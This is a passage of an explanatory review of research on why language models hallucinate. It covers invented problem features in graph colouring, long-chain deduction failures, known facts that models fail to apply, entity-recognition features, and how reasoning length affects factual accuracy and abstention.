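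Output limits explain less than Lawsen's title suggests. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the solution for eight discs takes about 2,550 tokens, and only solutions for 13 or more discs exceed the 64,000-token limit. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models choose to stop early. Some probably did, and a model that says it is stopping has not hallucinated. But Claude also made illegal or wrong moves long before it reached the limit. Its first error often came at around move 100 with 10 discs, and before move 50 with 12.

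Lawsen's third test had too few trials for firm conclusions. It also doesn't show whether a model can track the discs, because the program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise that a model can write from memory. The two papers together suggest that the models of mid-2025 could reproduce the method but could not reliably carry it out step by step for hundreds of moves. This is a weakness, but it matters little if the model can run a program.

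The number of moves is also a poor guide to difficulty across puzzles, since Claude could manage 31 moves of another puzzle but not 11 of River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. As with multiplication, rarity may explain some apparent reasoning failures.

### Friendships that the prompt does not contain

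The experiments described so far mostly show when models fail. In *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) used graph colouring to investigate why. A graph here is a set of points, some of them joined by lines called edges. The task is to colour the points so that no edge joins two points of the same colour, or to answer that this is impossible.

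Heyman and Zylberberg also put the problem in everyday terms. Eight people are going to a party, each in a red, blue, green or yellow shirt, and nobody wants to match a friend. The prompt lists every friendship. In a smaller example with only red and green shirts, Alice is friends with Bob, and Bob is friends with Carol. Alice and Carol can wear red and Bob green. If Alice and Carol were also friends, there would be no solution.

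Six reasoning models, two of them tested at several levels of reasoning effort, attempted 500 problems with eight points and four colours, five times each in each wording. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 10% of the solvable problems wrong in the mathematical wording and more than 20% in the party wording. At its highest level of reasoning effort, o3-mini made two errors in 5,000 attempts. For nearly every model, most errors consisted of calling a solvable problem impossible.

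In their reasoning traces, models sometimes referred to edges that the prompt did not list. This may explain the false answers of "impossible", because an extra edge can make a solvable problem impossible. Heyman and Zylberberg searched those answers for invented edges and checked whether the answer would have been right if the edges had existed. That was true in 33 of 39 cases for DeepSeek-R1 in the mathematical wording and in 15 of 16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the party wording. It was true in only 17 of 143 cases for Grok 3 Mini at low effort in the mathematical wording, so most of that model's errors must have had other causes. These counts may be too low, because the search could have missed some invented edges.

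A trace does not always show how a model reached its answer, so Heyman and Zylberberg also ran a test that relied only on final answers. They had noticed that the models most often invented an edge between the last two points on the list, numbered 6 and 7, or George and Heather in the party version. They therefore built solvable problems that would become impossible if George and Heather were friends. If invented edges cause wrong answers, these problems should produce more wrong answers, and they did for almost every model. This is good evidence that the invented edges cause errors and are not just part of a faulty explanation written afterwards.

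Among problems with the same number of edges, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 made fewer errors on those where a simple search is less likely to succeed. Poor searching would produce more errors on these problems, so the result counts against the same researchers' earlier suspicion that models failed because they did not search thoroughly enough for a solution.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) had already described this fault in GPT-4. When checking finished colourings, GPT-4 typically picked two points of the same colour that had no edge between them and claimed that they were connected. More reasoning steps seem to give the fault more chances to appear. With 12 points and six colours, Grok 3 Mini at high effort invented edges considerably more often than it did with eight points, although it still got at most a few percent of the answers wrong.

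### A slip or a false premise

A model that invents a friendship contradicts the prompt, but a model can also read the question correctly and still make an arithmetic mistake. Suppose a theatre has 18 rows of 24 seats, 57 seats are reserved for staff, and tickets for the rest cost $8 each. A user asks how much a full house will bring in. The table compares the correct calculation with two incorrect ones.

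| Step | Correct | Slip at step two | False premise at step two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Count the seats | 18 × 24 = 432 | 18 × 24 = 432 | 18 × 24 = 432 |
| 2. Subtract reserved seats | 432 − 57 = 375 | 432 − 57 = 385 | 432 − 75 = 357 |
| 3. Multiply by the price | 375 × $8 = $3,000 | 385 × $8 = $3,080 | 357 × $8 = $2,856 |

In the third column, the model subtracts wrongly and then correctly multiplies the wrong result. Dziri and colleagues call the wrong subtraction a local error and the wrong total that follows from it a propagation error. In their experiments, propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones, so one mistake often made several later results wrong. In the last column, the arithmetic is correct, but the model has used 75 reserved seats when the question says 57.

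Any wrong result that the model states as fact is a hallucination, including the reply "A full house will bring in $3,080". *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, also counts such errors as hallucinations, but it records unsupported premises, invalid steps and the reuse of earlier errors separately.

The distinction affects how to fix the error. A calculator would correct the slip, but it would not detect that 432 − 75 was the wrong calculation. Likewise, a graph-colouring program would solve the wrong problem if the model gave it an invented friendship. Catching a false premise requires comparing the working with the question.

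Models can also reach a correct final answer through incorrect working. When a version of GPT-3 trained by Dziri and colleagues multiplied 4-digit by 2-digit numbers, 82.3% of its correct answers had at least one error in the steps. In the tests by Chapra and colleagues, the figure was 14.5%. Tests that check only the final answer miss false statements in the working, which matter if a user reads it.

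### Where accuracy falls in 2026

Language models can now handle the number of reasoning steps that defeated them in 2023. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when that tier launched in July 2025. Researchers now need much longer chains of reasoning to find where accuracy falls.

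In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave 16 open models chains of rules with random names, such as "if A then B, if B then C", and asked whether the last statement was true. Most models were almost perfect even with 128 rules. But the right answer was always "True", so a model could get full marks without following the chain.

Islam and colleagues also added a premise that contradicted one in the middle of a five-step chain, and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. Models without special reasoning training scored almost zero, and reasoning models did better but were still unreliable. A habit of answering "True" would produce both the near-perfect scores on long chains and the near-zero scores on contradictions. The prompt didn't tell the models to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict, so some of the low scores may reflect unclear instructions.

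In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) avoided this problem by making exactly half the answers "yes". They wrote 2,400 small programs in Prolog, a programming language for logic. Each program lists facts and rules in random order, and the model has to decide whether a given statement follows from them. The depth of a problem is the length of its longest chain of rules.

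All eight models were nearly perfect on shallow problems, but beyond depth 10 most of them approached 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with GPT-5.5 until depth 12 but was near chance at depth 22. GPT-5.5 did best, with 67% right at depth 20. If it gave the same answer whenever it couldn't solve a problem, it solved only about a third of the problems at that depth. An ordinary Prolog interpreter solves even the largest problems in half a second.

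The total number of steps in these problems grows much faster than the depth, because most rules have several conditions and each condition needs its own rule or fact. So these results don't mean that leading models fail after 10 or 20 steps. At depth 22, the median problem is 62,000 tokens long. The models also had to work without running code and with a cap on output length, which the smaller Qwen models often hit before they reached an answer. GPT-6 Astra was not tested.

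Deeper problems are also longer, so Al-Negheimish and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the effects of depth and length. They asked four open models questions of different depths about the same programs, all about 2,600 tokens long. Average accuracy fell from 85.5% for questions that needed only one fact to 68.3% at depth 10. The number of steps therefore matters even when prompt length stays the same, although length also had an effect.

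As the problems got deeper, several models increasingly answered that the statement could not be proved. They often justified this by saying that a fact was missing when it was in the prompt. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so for 97 of the 100 statements that could be proved. Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that the models in effect give up and default to "no". If they are right, the claim that a fact is missing may be produced to fit the answer, whereas the invented friendships in graph colouring led to the answer.

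Even correct "no" answers often came with false reasons. GPT-5.5 correctly answered "no" 84 times at depth 22, but its reasoning summary identified the missing fact in only 34 of those cases. In another 21, the summary listed a different fact as missing, although the program supports it.

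## Experiments that separate missing knowledge from misused knowledge

A model that answers wrongly may lack a fact it needed, or it may know the fact and fail to use it. Researchers can tell these cases apart by asking about each fact separately and then asking a question that combines them. Press and colleagues did this with two-step questions in 2022. More recent experiments repeat the test on newer models, and others look inside a model for signs that it recognizes a subject. Both kinds of error appear in these experiments, though lucky guesses on the single-fact questions can make misused knowledge look more common than it is.

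### Two scientists and one decisive fact

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built a test called TrapQA around pairs of similar scientists. One question describes a theoretical physicist who delivered the Josiah Willard Gibbs Lectureship, became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society and never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model must choose between Edward Witten and Albert Einstein. The answer is Witten, because Einstein won the prize. In separate conversations, the model also answers a yes-or-no question about whether each man received the prize.

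Hu and colleagues found the pairs by comparing the Wikipedia-linked profiles of 9,090 scientists, with the names removed, and keeping the most similar 0.01%. Google's Gemini wrote the descriptions, and 2,925 questions remained after checks. Four models, each at two levels of reasoning, answered them first with only the two names and then with both profiles in the prompt. The models had no search tools and had to pick a name, so the figures are error rates.

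| Model | Names only | Profiles supplied | Names only, both facts known | Names only, at least one fact missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9% | 0.2% | 19.0% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.2% | 0% | 2.6% | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 34.5% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 6.0% | 27.9% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 11.8% | 0% | 7.9% | 34.5% |
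| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 10.3% | 0% | 6.3% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 2.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 3.2% | 0% | 2.6% | 27.3% |

Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the models had only the names. With the profiles, six of the eight configurations made no errors, so the models can easily compare two scientists when given the facts.

Most of the models were much more likely to make errors when they were missing a fact, but 36% to 80% of errors, depending on the configuration, occurred when the model had answered both separate questions correctly. Hu and colleagues conclude that models often have the relevant facts but fail to apply them.

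The shares are probably too high, because yes-or-no questions are easy to guess. A model that guesses whether Witten won the prize is right about half the time, so for every question on which it misses one fact, there may be another on which it guesses that fact correctly. At low reasoning, Claude missed exactly one fact on 667 questions and both on 25. If all these misses were coin-toss guesses, about 640 of the 2,233 questions for which it seemed to know both facts involved a lucky guess. If Claude erred on those 640 as often as it did on questions with a missed fact, they would account for about 255 of its 424 errors on "known" questions.

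That still leaves about 170 errors that guessing doesn't explain. At high reasoning, the same estimate gives about 107 errors from lucky guesses, but Claude made only 66, so guessing could explain them all. Guessing explains less than a third of Gemini's errors. The estimate may overstate the effect of guessing, since a model can also miss a fact because it firmly believes something false. But the estimate means TrapQA gives good evidence of misused knowledge for some models and weak evidence for others.

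### Why a known fact loses

Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to associations that are very common in the training text. For example, a description might fit both Einstein and Enrico Fermi but add that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. A model may still answer "Einstein" because special relativity and Einstein so often appear together.

They also prove that the more frequent association wins under certain conditions. One condition is that, once the prompt has suggested the two candidates, the rest of it doesn't change which is more plausible. This condition assumes much of the conclusion, because the decisive fact is supposed to change which candidate is more plausible. They also didn't measure how often any association appears in training text.

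The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, and every configuration made fewer errors on these than on the others. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning got 8.2% of them wrong, compared with 13.5% of the others. A simple preference for famous names therefore does not explain the errors. Hu and colleagues suggest that they come instead from particular associations, such as a person's link to an award or university.

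Rarity is another possible explanation. The model has to recall a fact about the wrong candidate to rule that person out, and facts about famous people are easier to recall. When GPT-5.2 at high reasoning missed only the fact about the wrong candidate, it chose the wrong name 46% of the time, compared with 32% when it missed only the fact about the right one. The other configurations showed the same pattern.

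### Should you walk to the car wash?

The second part of TrapQA has 500 everyday questions that require no obscure knowledge. Each has two options, one of which is tempting but defeats the purpose. Hu and colleagues give the example of a car wash 50 metres away. Many models advise walking, presumably because people usually walk such short distances, but then the car doesn't get washed. In one test question, the user asks whether to tow a trailer to a pad where a tester is waiting to check its brakes, or to walk over without it.

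Gemini got 3.6% of the questions wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek without reasoning 36.4%. Missing facts can't explain most of these errors, because the prompt contains nearly everything the model needs. The errors are bad advice, though, and may not include any false statement of fact. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. When the operator of a live show needs to know where a spare cable is, the expected answer is to send a message over the headset or chat, but speaking quietly in person might be enough.

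### The same fact in different words

A model can also fail to give a fact that it gives correctly when the prompt is worded differently. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) studied this in Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. When they prompted it with "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of", it correctly continued with mathematics. When they asked what Barrow's professional field was, it replied that this was not clear from the biographical information provided.

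They then examined how each answer formed. A language model processes text in a series of layers, 32 in this case, and researchers can convert its internal state after each layer into a ranking of possible next words. At the layer where it did best, the right answer ranked first about 78% of the time for wordings that worked, but only 31% of the time for wordings that failed. This suggests that in most failures the model never retrieved the fact, while in some it retrieved the fact but later layers suppressed it.

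Jiang and colleagues count every failed wording as a hallucination, including abstentions like the reply about Barrow. Of about 200 failures they read, just over half named a wrong answer. Less popular subjects had only slightly more failures, which suggests that a fact's rarity matters less once the model has learned it.

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test of knowledge. The researchers asked small open models each question six times and counted a fact as known only if all six answers were right. The models had to produce the answer themselves, so lucky guesses were much less likely than on TrapQA. The researchers then asked the known questions again after various introductions, such as an instruction to be truthful or a story about a weak student named Bob who only needs to pass a test.

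The models got between 4% and 14% of the known questions wrong. Even an instruction to be truthful could cause such errors. Llama 3.1 8B knew that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear, but answered "Arctic fox" when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". Some answers may have changed for another reason, because the first round of prompts contained three example questions with answers and the second only one.

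Missing knowledge caused far more errors than misused knowledge. On TriviaQA, Llama failed all six attempts at 31% of the trivia questions. Another 66% counted as known, and with realistic introductions Llama got about 5% of those wrong, or 3.4% of the whole set. There were therefore about nine unknown answers for every known answer it got wrong. Misused knowledge seems to be a smaller problem for simple questions than for those that set two candidates against each other.

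Simhi and colleagues checked their sorting of errors into known and unknown facts with a method called steering. They computed the average difference between the model's internal states for right and wrong answers, then added it to the model's internal state as it ran to push it towards right answers. Steering corrected 13–21% of the errors on known facts but only 5–7% of those on unknown facts. Since steering adds no new facts, this supports the distinction, although most errors on known facts remained.

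They also sorted errors by certainty, which they measured mainly from the probabilities a model gave its possible answers. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts had high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. These errors recurred across different introductions more often than the others, so asking again may not expose them. Low certainty doesn't help the user much either if the model states its answer without hedging. All the models date from 2024 and have at most 27 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

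### Recognizing the name

A model has to recognize a person before it recalls a fact about them. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this recognition in small Gemma and Llama models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to one recognizable thing.

Some of the model's internal features were active almost only for names it knew, and others almost only for names it did not know. One feature of the first kind was active for the basketball player LeBron James, the film *12 Angry Men* and the song "Yellow Submarine". One of the second kind was active for an invented player called Wilson Brown and the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". This correlation doesn't show that the model uses these features to decide whether to answer.

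Ferrando and colleagues therefore changed the features to see how the answers would change. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 2B, the model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects and also declined to answer about a well-known basketball player. When they altered the model so it could no longer represent this feature, it declined far fewer questions. Strengthening the known-name feature only slightly reduced how often the model declined, but led it to invent an answer about Wilson Brown.

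These interventions show that the features affect whether the model abstains. The features also affect recall, since strengthening the unknown-name feature made the parts of the model that look up facts pay less attention to the name. Ferrando and colleagues separately found a feature linked to uncertainty that predicted wrong answers moderately well, but that result is only a correlation.

Anthropic's researchers traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported it in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025. They asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. It didn't recognize the name and declined to say, but when they had it continue a sentence about Batkin's sport instead, it answered "pickleball".

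The researchers found "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when a user asks a question. When the model recognizes a name such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress them and it answers. To test this, the researchers activated the known-name features in a question about Batkin, and the model named an apparently random sport. When they suppressed the known-name features in a question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave doubtful replies such as "Hypothetical".

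A familiar name can therefore switch off the default refusal even if the model hasn't learned the fact requested. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked about their less famous colleague Josh Batson, it replied that it could not confidently name one. The known-name features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

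This may make obscure facts about famous people especially risky. The model is more likely to abstain when the name is obscure, but whether it knows the answer depends on how common the fact is. A user who asks about a celebrity's minor publications could therefore get a confidently invented answer instead of "I don't know".

This account of the mechanism is incomplete. Activating the unknown-name features didn't make the model decline to answer a question about Michael Jordan, and the researchers had to change features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects. The Karpathy case is also a single example from a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times.

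A similar conflict appears in questions with many steps. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) reports that some of a model's attention heads, the parts that move information between words, promote the right answer while others promote a wrong one. Disabling the heads that promoted wrong answers allowed the model to answer correctly. The paper also finds that certain types of error are more common in problems with more steps. It suggests that extra steps intensify the conflict, but this is still a hypothesis.

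### Obscure court cases and harder questions

To compare the effects of rarity and difficulty directly, researchers need to vary both in the same experiment. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) came close to doing this in *Large Legal Fictions*, using questions about American court cases. They sampled 5,000 cases from each of three levels of federal court and wrote 14 kinds of question, grouped into three levels of difficulty. The easiest questions are about details such as which court decided a case, the middle group is about the contents of the opinion, and the hardest are about things such as the case's central holding (the legal rule it established).

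Dahl and colleagues tested four models from 2023 on legal questions. On the questions they could check against legal records, ChatGPT 4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. Hallucinations became more common as the questions became more complex. When asked whether two cases agreed with each other, the models were wrong about half the time, no better than guessing. When asked for a case's central holding, they hallucinated at least 63% of the time. This is a minimum because Dahl and colleagues asked each of these questions twice and counted only contradictions, so they missed any false answer that a model repeated.

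The models also did worse on rarer cases. They did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on district court cases. Within the Supreme Court, Dahl and colleagues ranked cases by how central they are in the citation network. Hallucinations fell steeply above the 90th percentile for every model except Llama 2, so those models were much more reliable on the most famous cases than on other important ones.

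Neither comparison isolates its cause. The question "Which court decided this case?" has one possible answer for the Supreme Court, 13 for the appeals courts and 94 for the district courts, so the difference between court levels is partly due to how easy the answer is to guess. The complex questions don't always require more reasoning. Quoting a sentence from an opinion takes no more steps than naming its author, but far fewer documents contain the sentence. The results on prominence combine all the Supreme Court questions, so they don't show whether prominence matters more for the hard ones.

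*CommonWhy* (2026) controls the reasoning better. Its why-questions about people, places and things use the same patterns of reasoning for well-known and little-known subjects. All the systems tested did worse on the little-known half, but the best of them, OpenAI's o3, dropped only from 68.5% to 67.9%. Since o3 failed nearly a third of the questions even about well-known subjects, obscurity can't have been its main problem. The test splits subjects into two halves by how many facts Wikidata records about them, so it could miss a larger effect among the least-known subjects.

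### Do the two effects add or multiply?

Suppose a model must recall one fact and then reason from it correctly to answer a question. If the two steps are independent, the model's chance of success is its chance of recalling the fact times its chance of reasoning correctly. The table gives the resulting error rates for a hypothetical model.

| | Easy reasoning (95% success) | Hard reasoning (60% success) |
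|---|---|---|
| Common fact (90% recalled) | 14.5% | 46% |
| Rare fact (50% recalled) | 52.5% | 70% |

Because the success rates multiply, the error rates can't simply be added or multiplied. Harder reasoning raises the error rate by 31.5 percentage points for the common fact but only 17.5 for the rare one, because the model would often have got the rare one wrong anyway. Adding the separate effects of rarity and difficulty would predict an error rate of 84% for the rare fact with harder reasoning, instead of the correct 70%. An experiment could therefore find that difficulty raises the error rate less for rare facts even if the model reasons equally well about both.

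TrapQA allows a rough check by having the model reason more instead of making the question easier. High reasoning multiplied the success rate by 1.20 when Claude knew both facts and by 1.18 when it had missed at least one, which is close to what independence predicts. For DeepSeek, the figures were 1.43 and 1.23, so reasoning helped more when the facts were available. The comparison is loose because the models answered the separate questions again at each reasoning level, so the set of "known" questions changed. A model can also choose the right name by luck.

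Yang and colleagues (2024) found evidence against full independence between steps. Their models knew both facts in each pair, but how often they could combine them without written steps depended heavily on the kind of fact that linked the two. Multiplying the success rates is a better starting point than adding the error rates, but it can badly underestimate errors when a model has to recall and combine facts without written steps.

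## Experiments that vary how much the model reasons about the same question

Many models can answer a question either directly or after writing a reasoning trace ("thinking"). Researchers can ask the same model the same question both ways, which keeps its stored knowledge fixed. They can also compare a reasoning model with an ordinary model from the same family, but the two were trained differently, so the reasoning may not explain the difference between them.

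The same model recalls facts better with some thinking than with none. Longer thinking mostly leads models to attempt more questions, including ones they get wrong. Comparisons between differently trained models give mixed results.

### Thinking on or off

Thinking should help with long calculations, but it's less obvious why it would help with a question like when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, which only requires recalling a year. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 simple template questions from EntityQuestions.

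The researchers sampled up to 100 answers to each question with thinking on and again with it off, then estimated the chance that at least one of *k* answers was right. Thinking raised this chance for every model on both question sets. The gap often widened as *k* grew, and in some cases thinking nearly doubled the chance of a right answer. So the models had stored some facts that they almost never produced when answering directly. Thinking can help a model recall a birthday only if that birthday was in its training text.

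The benefit was no larger for questions that need reasoning or several steps, though the set has too few of these for a precise comparison. Gekhman and colleagues therefore looked for other explanations. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning trace with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. The table shows the accuracy of a single answer.

| Text before the answer | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
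|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

Meaningless filler gave most of the improvement. A model does some computation for every token, so a longer text gives it more computation before it answers. Writing the filler sentence only once helped less, which supports this explanation. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit grew as the filler lengthened to about 2,000 tokens, then shrank.

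For example, Gemini answered a question about Pennington with 2019 without thinking and with 2018, the correct year, with thinking. Its reasoning trace contained only a restatement of the question and a plan for a web search that it could not run. Gemini also answered 2018 with filler of the same length.

The content of the reasoning trace matters too, especially when the model gets many attempts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from each trace, removed any statement that revealed the answer, and showed the list to the model with thinking turned off. The model did considerably better with this list than with filler of similar length. When they asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model wrongly answered "Jitari Malla" without thinking. Given its own list of the earlier kings, it correctly named Birendra, but with filler it named the seventh king.

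### False facts in the reasoning trace

A model can recall false facts while reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini check each recalled fact with a web search, then compared reasoning traces that had only correct facts with traces that had at least one false fact. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the traces with only correct facts ended in a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with a false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

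Hard questions make both false facts and wrong answers more likely, so these gaps don't show that false facts cause wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore also compared traces for the same question. For each question, they plotted the share of traces with a false fact that reached the right answer against the share of clean traces that did. If false facts made no difference, the points should lie around a line with a slope of 1. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, so right answers still seemed less common after a false fact.

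This evidence is weaker than it looks because some of the shares came from as few as 10 traces. Random error in the shares for clean traces flattens the line even if false facts have no effect. A model may also come closer to recalling a subject on some attempts than on others, which would improve both the trace and the answer. A direct test would insert a false fact into a trace and leave everything else unchanged.

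The association can still be used to improve accuracy. Keeping only the traces with verified facts raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. But this method needs a checker with web search, and that checker could often look up the answer itself.

### Thinking for longer

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) studied how thinking for longer affects the answers of 14 reasoning models to SimpleQA and two other sets of factual questions, without search. They told most of the models to answer only if sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They removed this instruction for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because, with it, both abstained on more than 80% of questions.

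For most of the models, accuracy did not rise consistently with more reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gained more than six percentage points on SimpleQA when their reasoning limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, mainly because the lower limit had often cut their reasoning short.

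Wrong answers often became more common when models thought longer. The table shows how the error rate on SimpleQA changed for the models with the clearest changes.

| Model | Change in error rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +25 |
| GPT-5 mini | more than +15 |
| o3-mini | +12 |
| GPT-5 | +9 |
| Grok-3 mini | −4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | more than −12 |

Changes in abstention explain most of these differences. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions on which it had abstained when it thought less. Grok-3 mini improved mostly by abstaining more. Of the wrong answers it no longer gave, 93% became abstentions and few became right answers.

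A trace from gpt-oss-20b shows how a model can express more confidence in a guess as it reasons. The question involved when a researcher had received an honour from an AI association. At low effort, the model considered a few possibilities and abstained. At high effort, it suggested "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, wrote that it was "fairly sure" and gave 2005 as its answer, which was wrong.

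Zhao and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias. They also report that when the model thinks for longer, wrong answers first appear 17% of the way through the trace instead of 46%. But the longer traces had more than eight times as many tokens, so the wrong answer probably appeared later in absolute terms, and more text followed it. The model may have been using that text to support a guess, but the position of the guess doesn't show that it was.

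These results are compatible with those of Gekhman and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues note that thinking can still be better than not thinking, but that the benefit of additional thinking levels off. Gekhman and colleagues also measured only right answers. A model that abstained less could give more right answers and more wrong ones, and their results would show only the first increase.

Zhao and colleagues add a theoretical argument that thinking gives a model no information about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, beyond what it learned in training. This limits the model's accuracy but doesn't show how close it is to that limit. The gains in *Thinking to Recall* suggest that models answering directly are often well below their limit.

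More reasoning doesn't always increase hallucination, even when the question is about something that doesn't exist. Jung and Gonen found that gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less about invented terms at medium reasoning effort than at low, although reasoning models as a group hallucinated more than other models.

The effect of reasoning can also depend on the kind of question when the prompt supplies the facts. *HalluWorld* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 with and without extended thinking. On questions that the models could answer by reading the prompt carefully, thinking lowered the hallucination rate from 2.8% to 1.1% for Sonnet and from 3.7% to 1.7% for Opus. On questions that required working out what would happen next, thinking raised the rate from 19.7% to 24.0% for Sonnet and from 20.1% to 25.2% for Opus. *HalluWorld* suggests that longer reasoning gives a model more chances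 to invent plausible intermediate events, but this is untested.

Thinking can also make some answers worse without this showing in the average. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) uses the term "thinking-induced hallucination" for cases where a model is right without thinking and wrong with it. Such cases do occur, but one pair of answers can't show that thinking caused the error, because a model with an even chance of being right will often switch from a right answer to a wrong one by luck.

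### Three reasoning models from OpenAI

The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), a safety report, contains some of the best-known evidence that reasoning increases hallucination. It includes results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The first two columns below are OpenAI's figures. The others are calculated on the assumption that its "hallucination rate" is the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly, which fits the numbers.

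| Model | Right | Wrong (error rate) | Neither | Hallucination rate among non-correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |

The newer o3 had twice the error rate of o1, but it also got more questions right. OpenAI explains that o3 makes more claims, both correct and incorrect. The table supports this, since o3 left 8% of the questions without a right or wrong answer, compared with 37% for o1. Somewhat fewer than half of the additional answers were right. The difference was smaller on SimpleQA, where o3 got 49% right and 51% wrong, and o1 got 47% right and 44% wrong.

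All three are reasoning models, so these results can't show how reasoning affects hallucination. They show only that one reasoning model guessed more than its predecessor, and OpenAI said more research was needed to find out why. o4-mini's small size partly explains its high error rate, because smaller models know less about the world.

### Twelve pairs of models

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared 12 reasoning models with versions that don't reason. Developers usually build a reasoning model by training an existing model on long reasoning traces, often written by a stronger model, or by using reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems such as mathematics questions and receives a reward for right answers. Some developers do both. The table shows how many of the reasoning models in each group were more accurate than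 their counterparts.

| Training | Pairs | Better on SimpleQA | Better on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example traces, then reinforcement learning | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Example traces only | 5 | 1 | 2 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the full training sequence tends to reduce hallucination and that either stage alone tends to increase it. Accuracy clearly follows this pattern, although some differences are small. DeepSeek-R1 answered 28.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3, but the other three models with the full training gained one percentage point or less on that test.

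Lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean more hallucination, because some reasoning models failed without giving any answer, and Yao and colleagues did not count abstentions separately. Accuracy fell most for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, which got 15.5% of TriviaQA right, compared with 45.4% for the model it came from. Models with only reinforcement learning tended to repeat the same thoughts. Another of these models, for example, kept repeating an invented line of television dialogue and never reached an answer. Yao and colleagues found this kind of repetition in 15–18% of that model's failures.

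In 1–5% of the failures that Yao and colleagues examined, the wrong answer came from a mismatch between the trace and the reply. For example, one model settled on one musician as the founder of the Red Hot Peppers, a jazz group, and then named someone else in its answer.

The 12 pairs also differ in more than the training sequence. The models come from several developers, who used different data and rewards, and Yao and colleagues trained none of them. One pair compares Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, so it doesn't test the effect of training. With thinking on, the model gained 0.9 percentage points on SimpleQA and 4.0 on TriviaQA, in line with the results of Gekhman and colleagues.

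By contrast, *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found much more hallucination in DeepSeek-R1 than in DeepSeek-V3 on TruthfulQA, HalluQA and HaluEval, and similar increases in other reasoning models. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the disagreement as unsettled.

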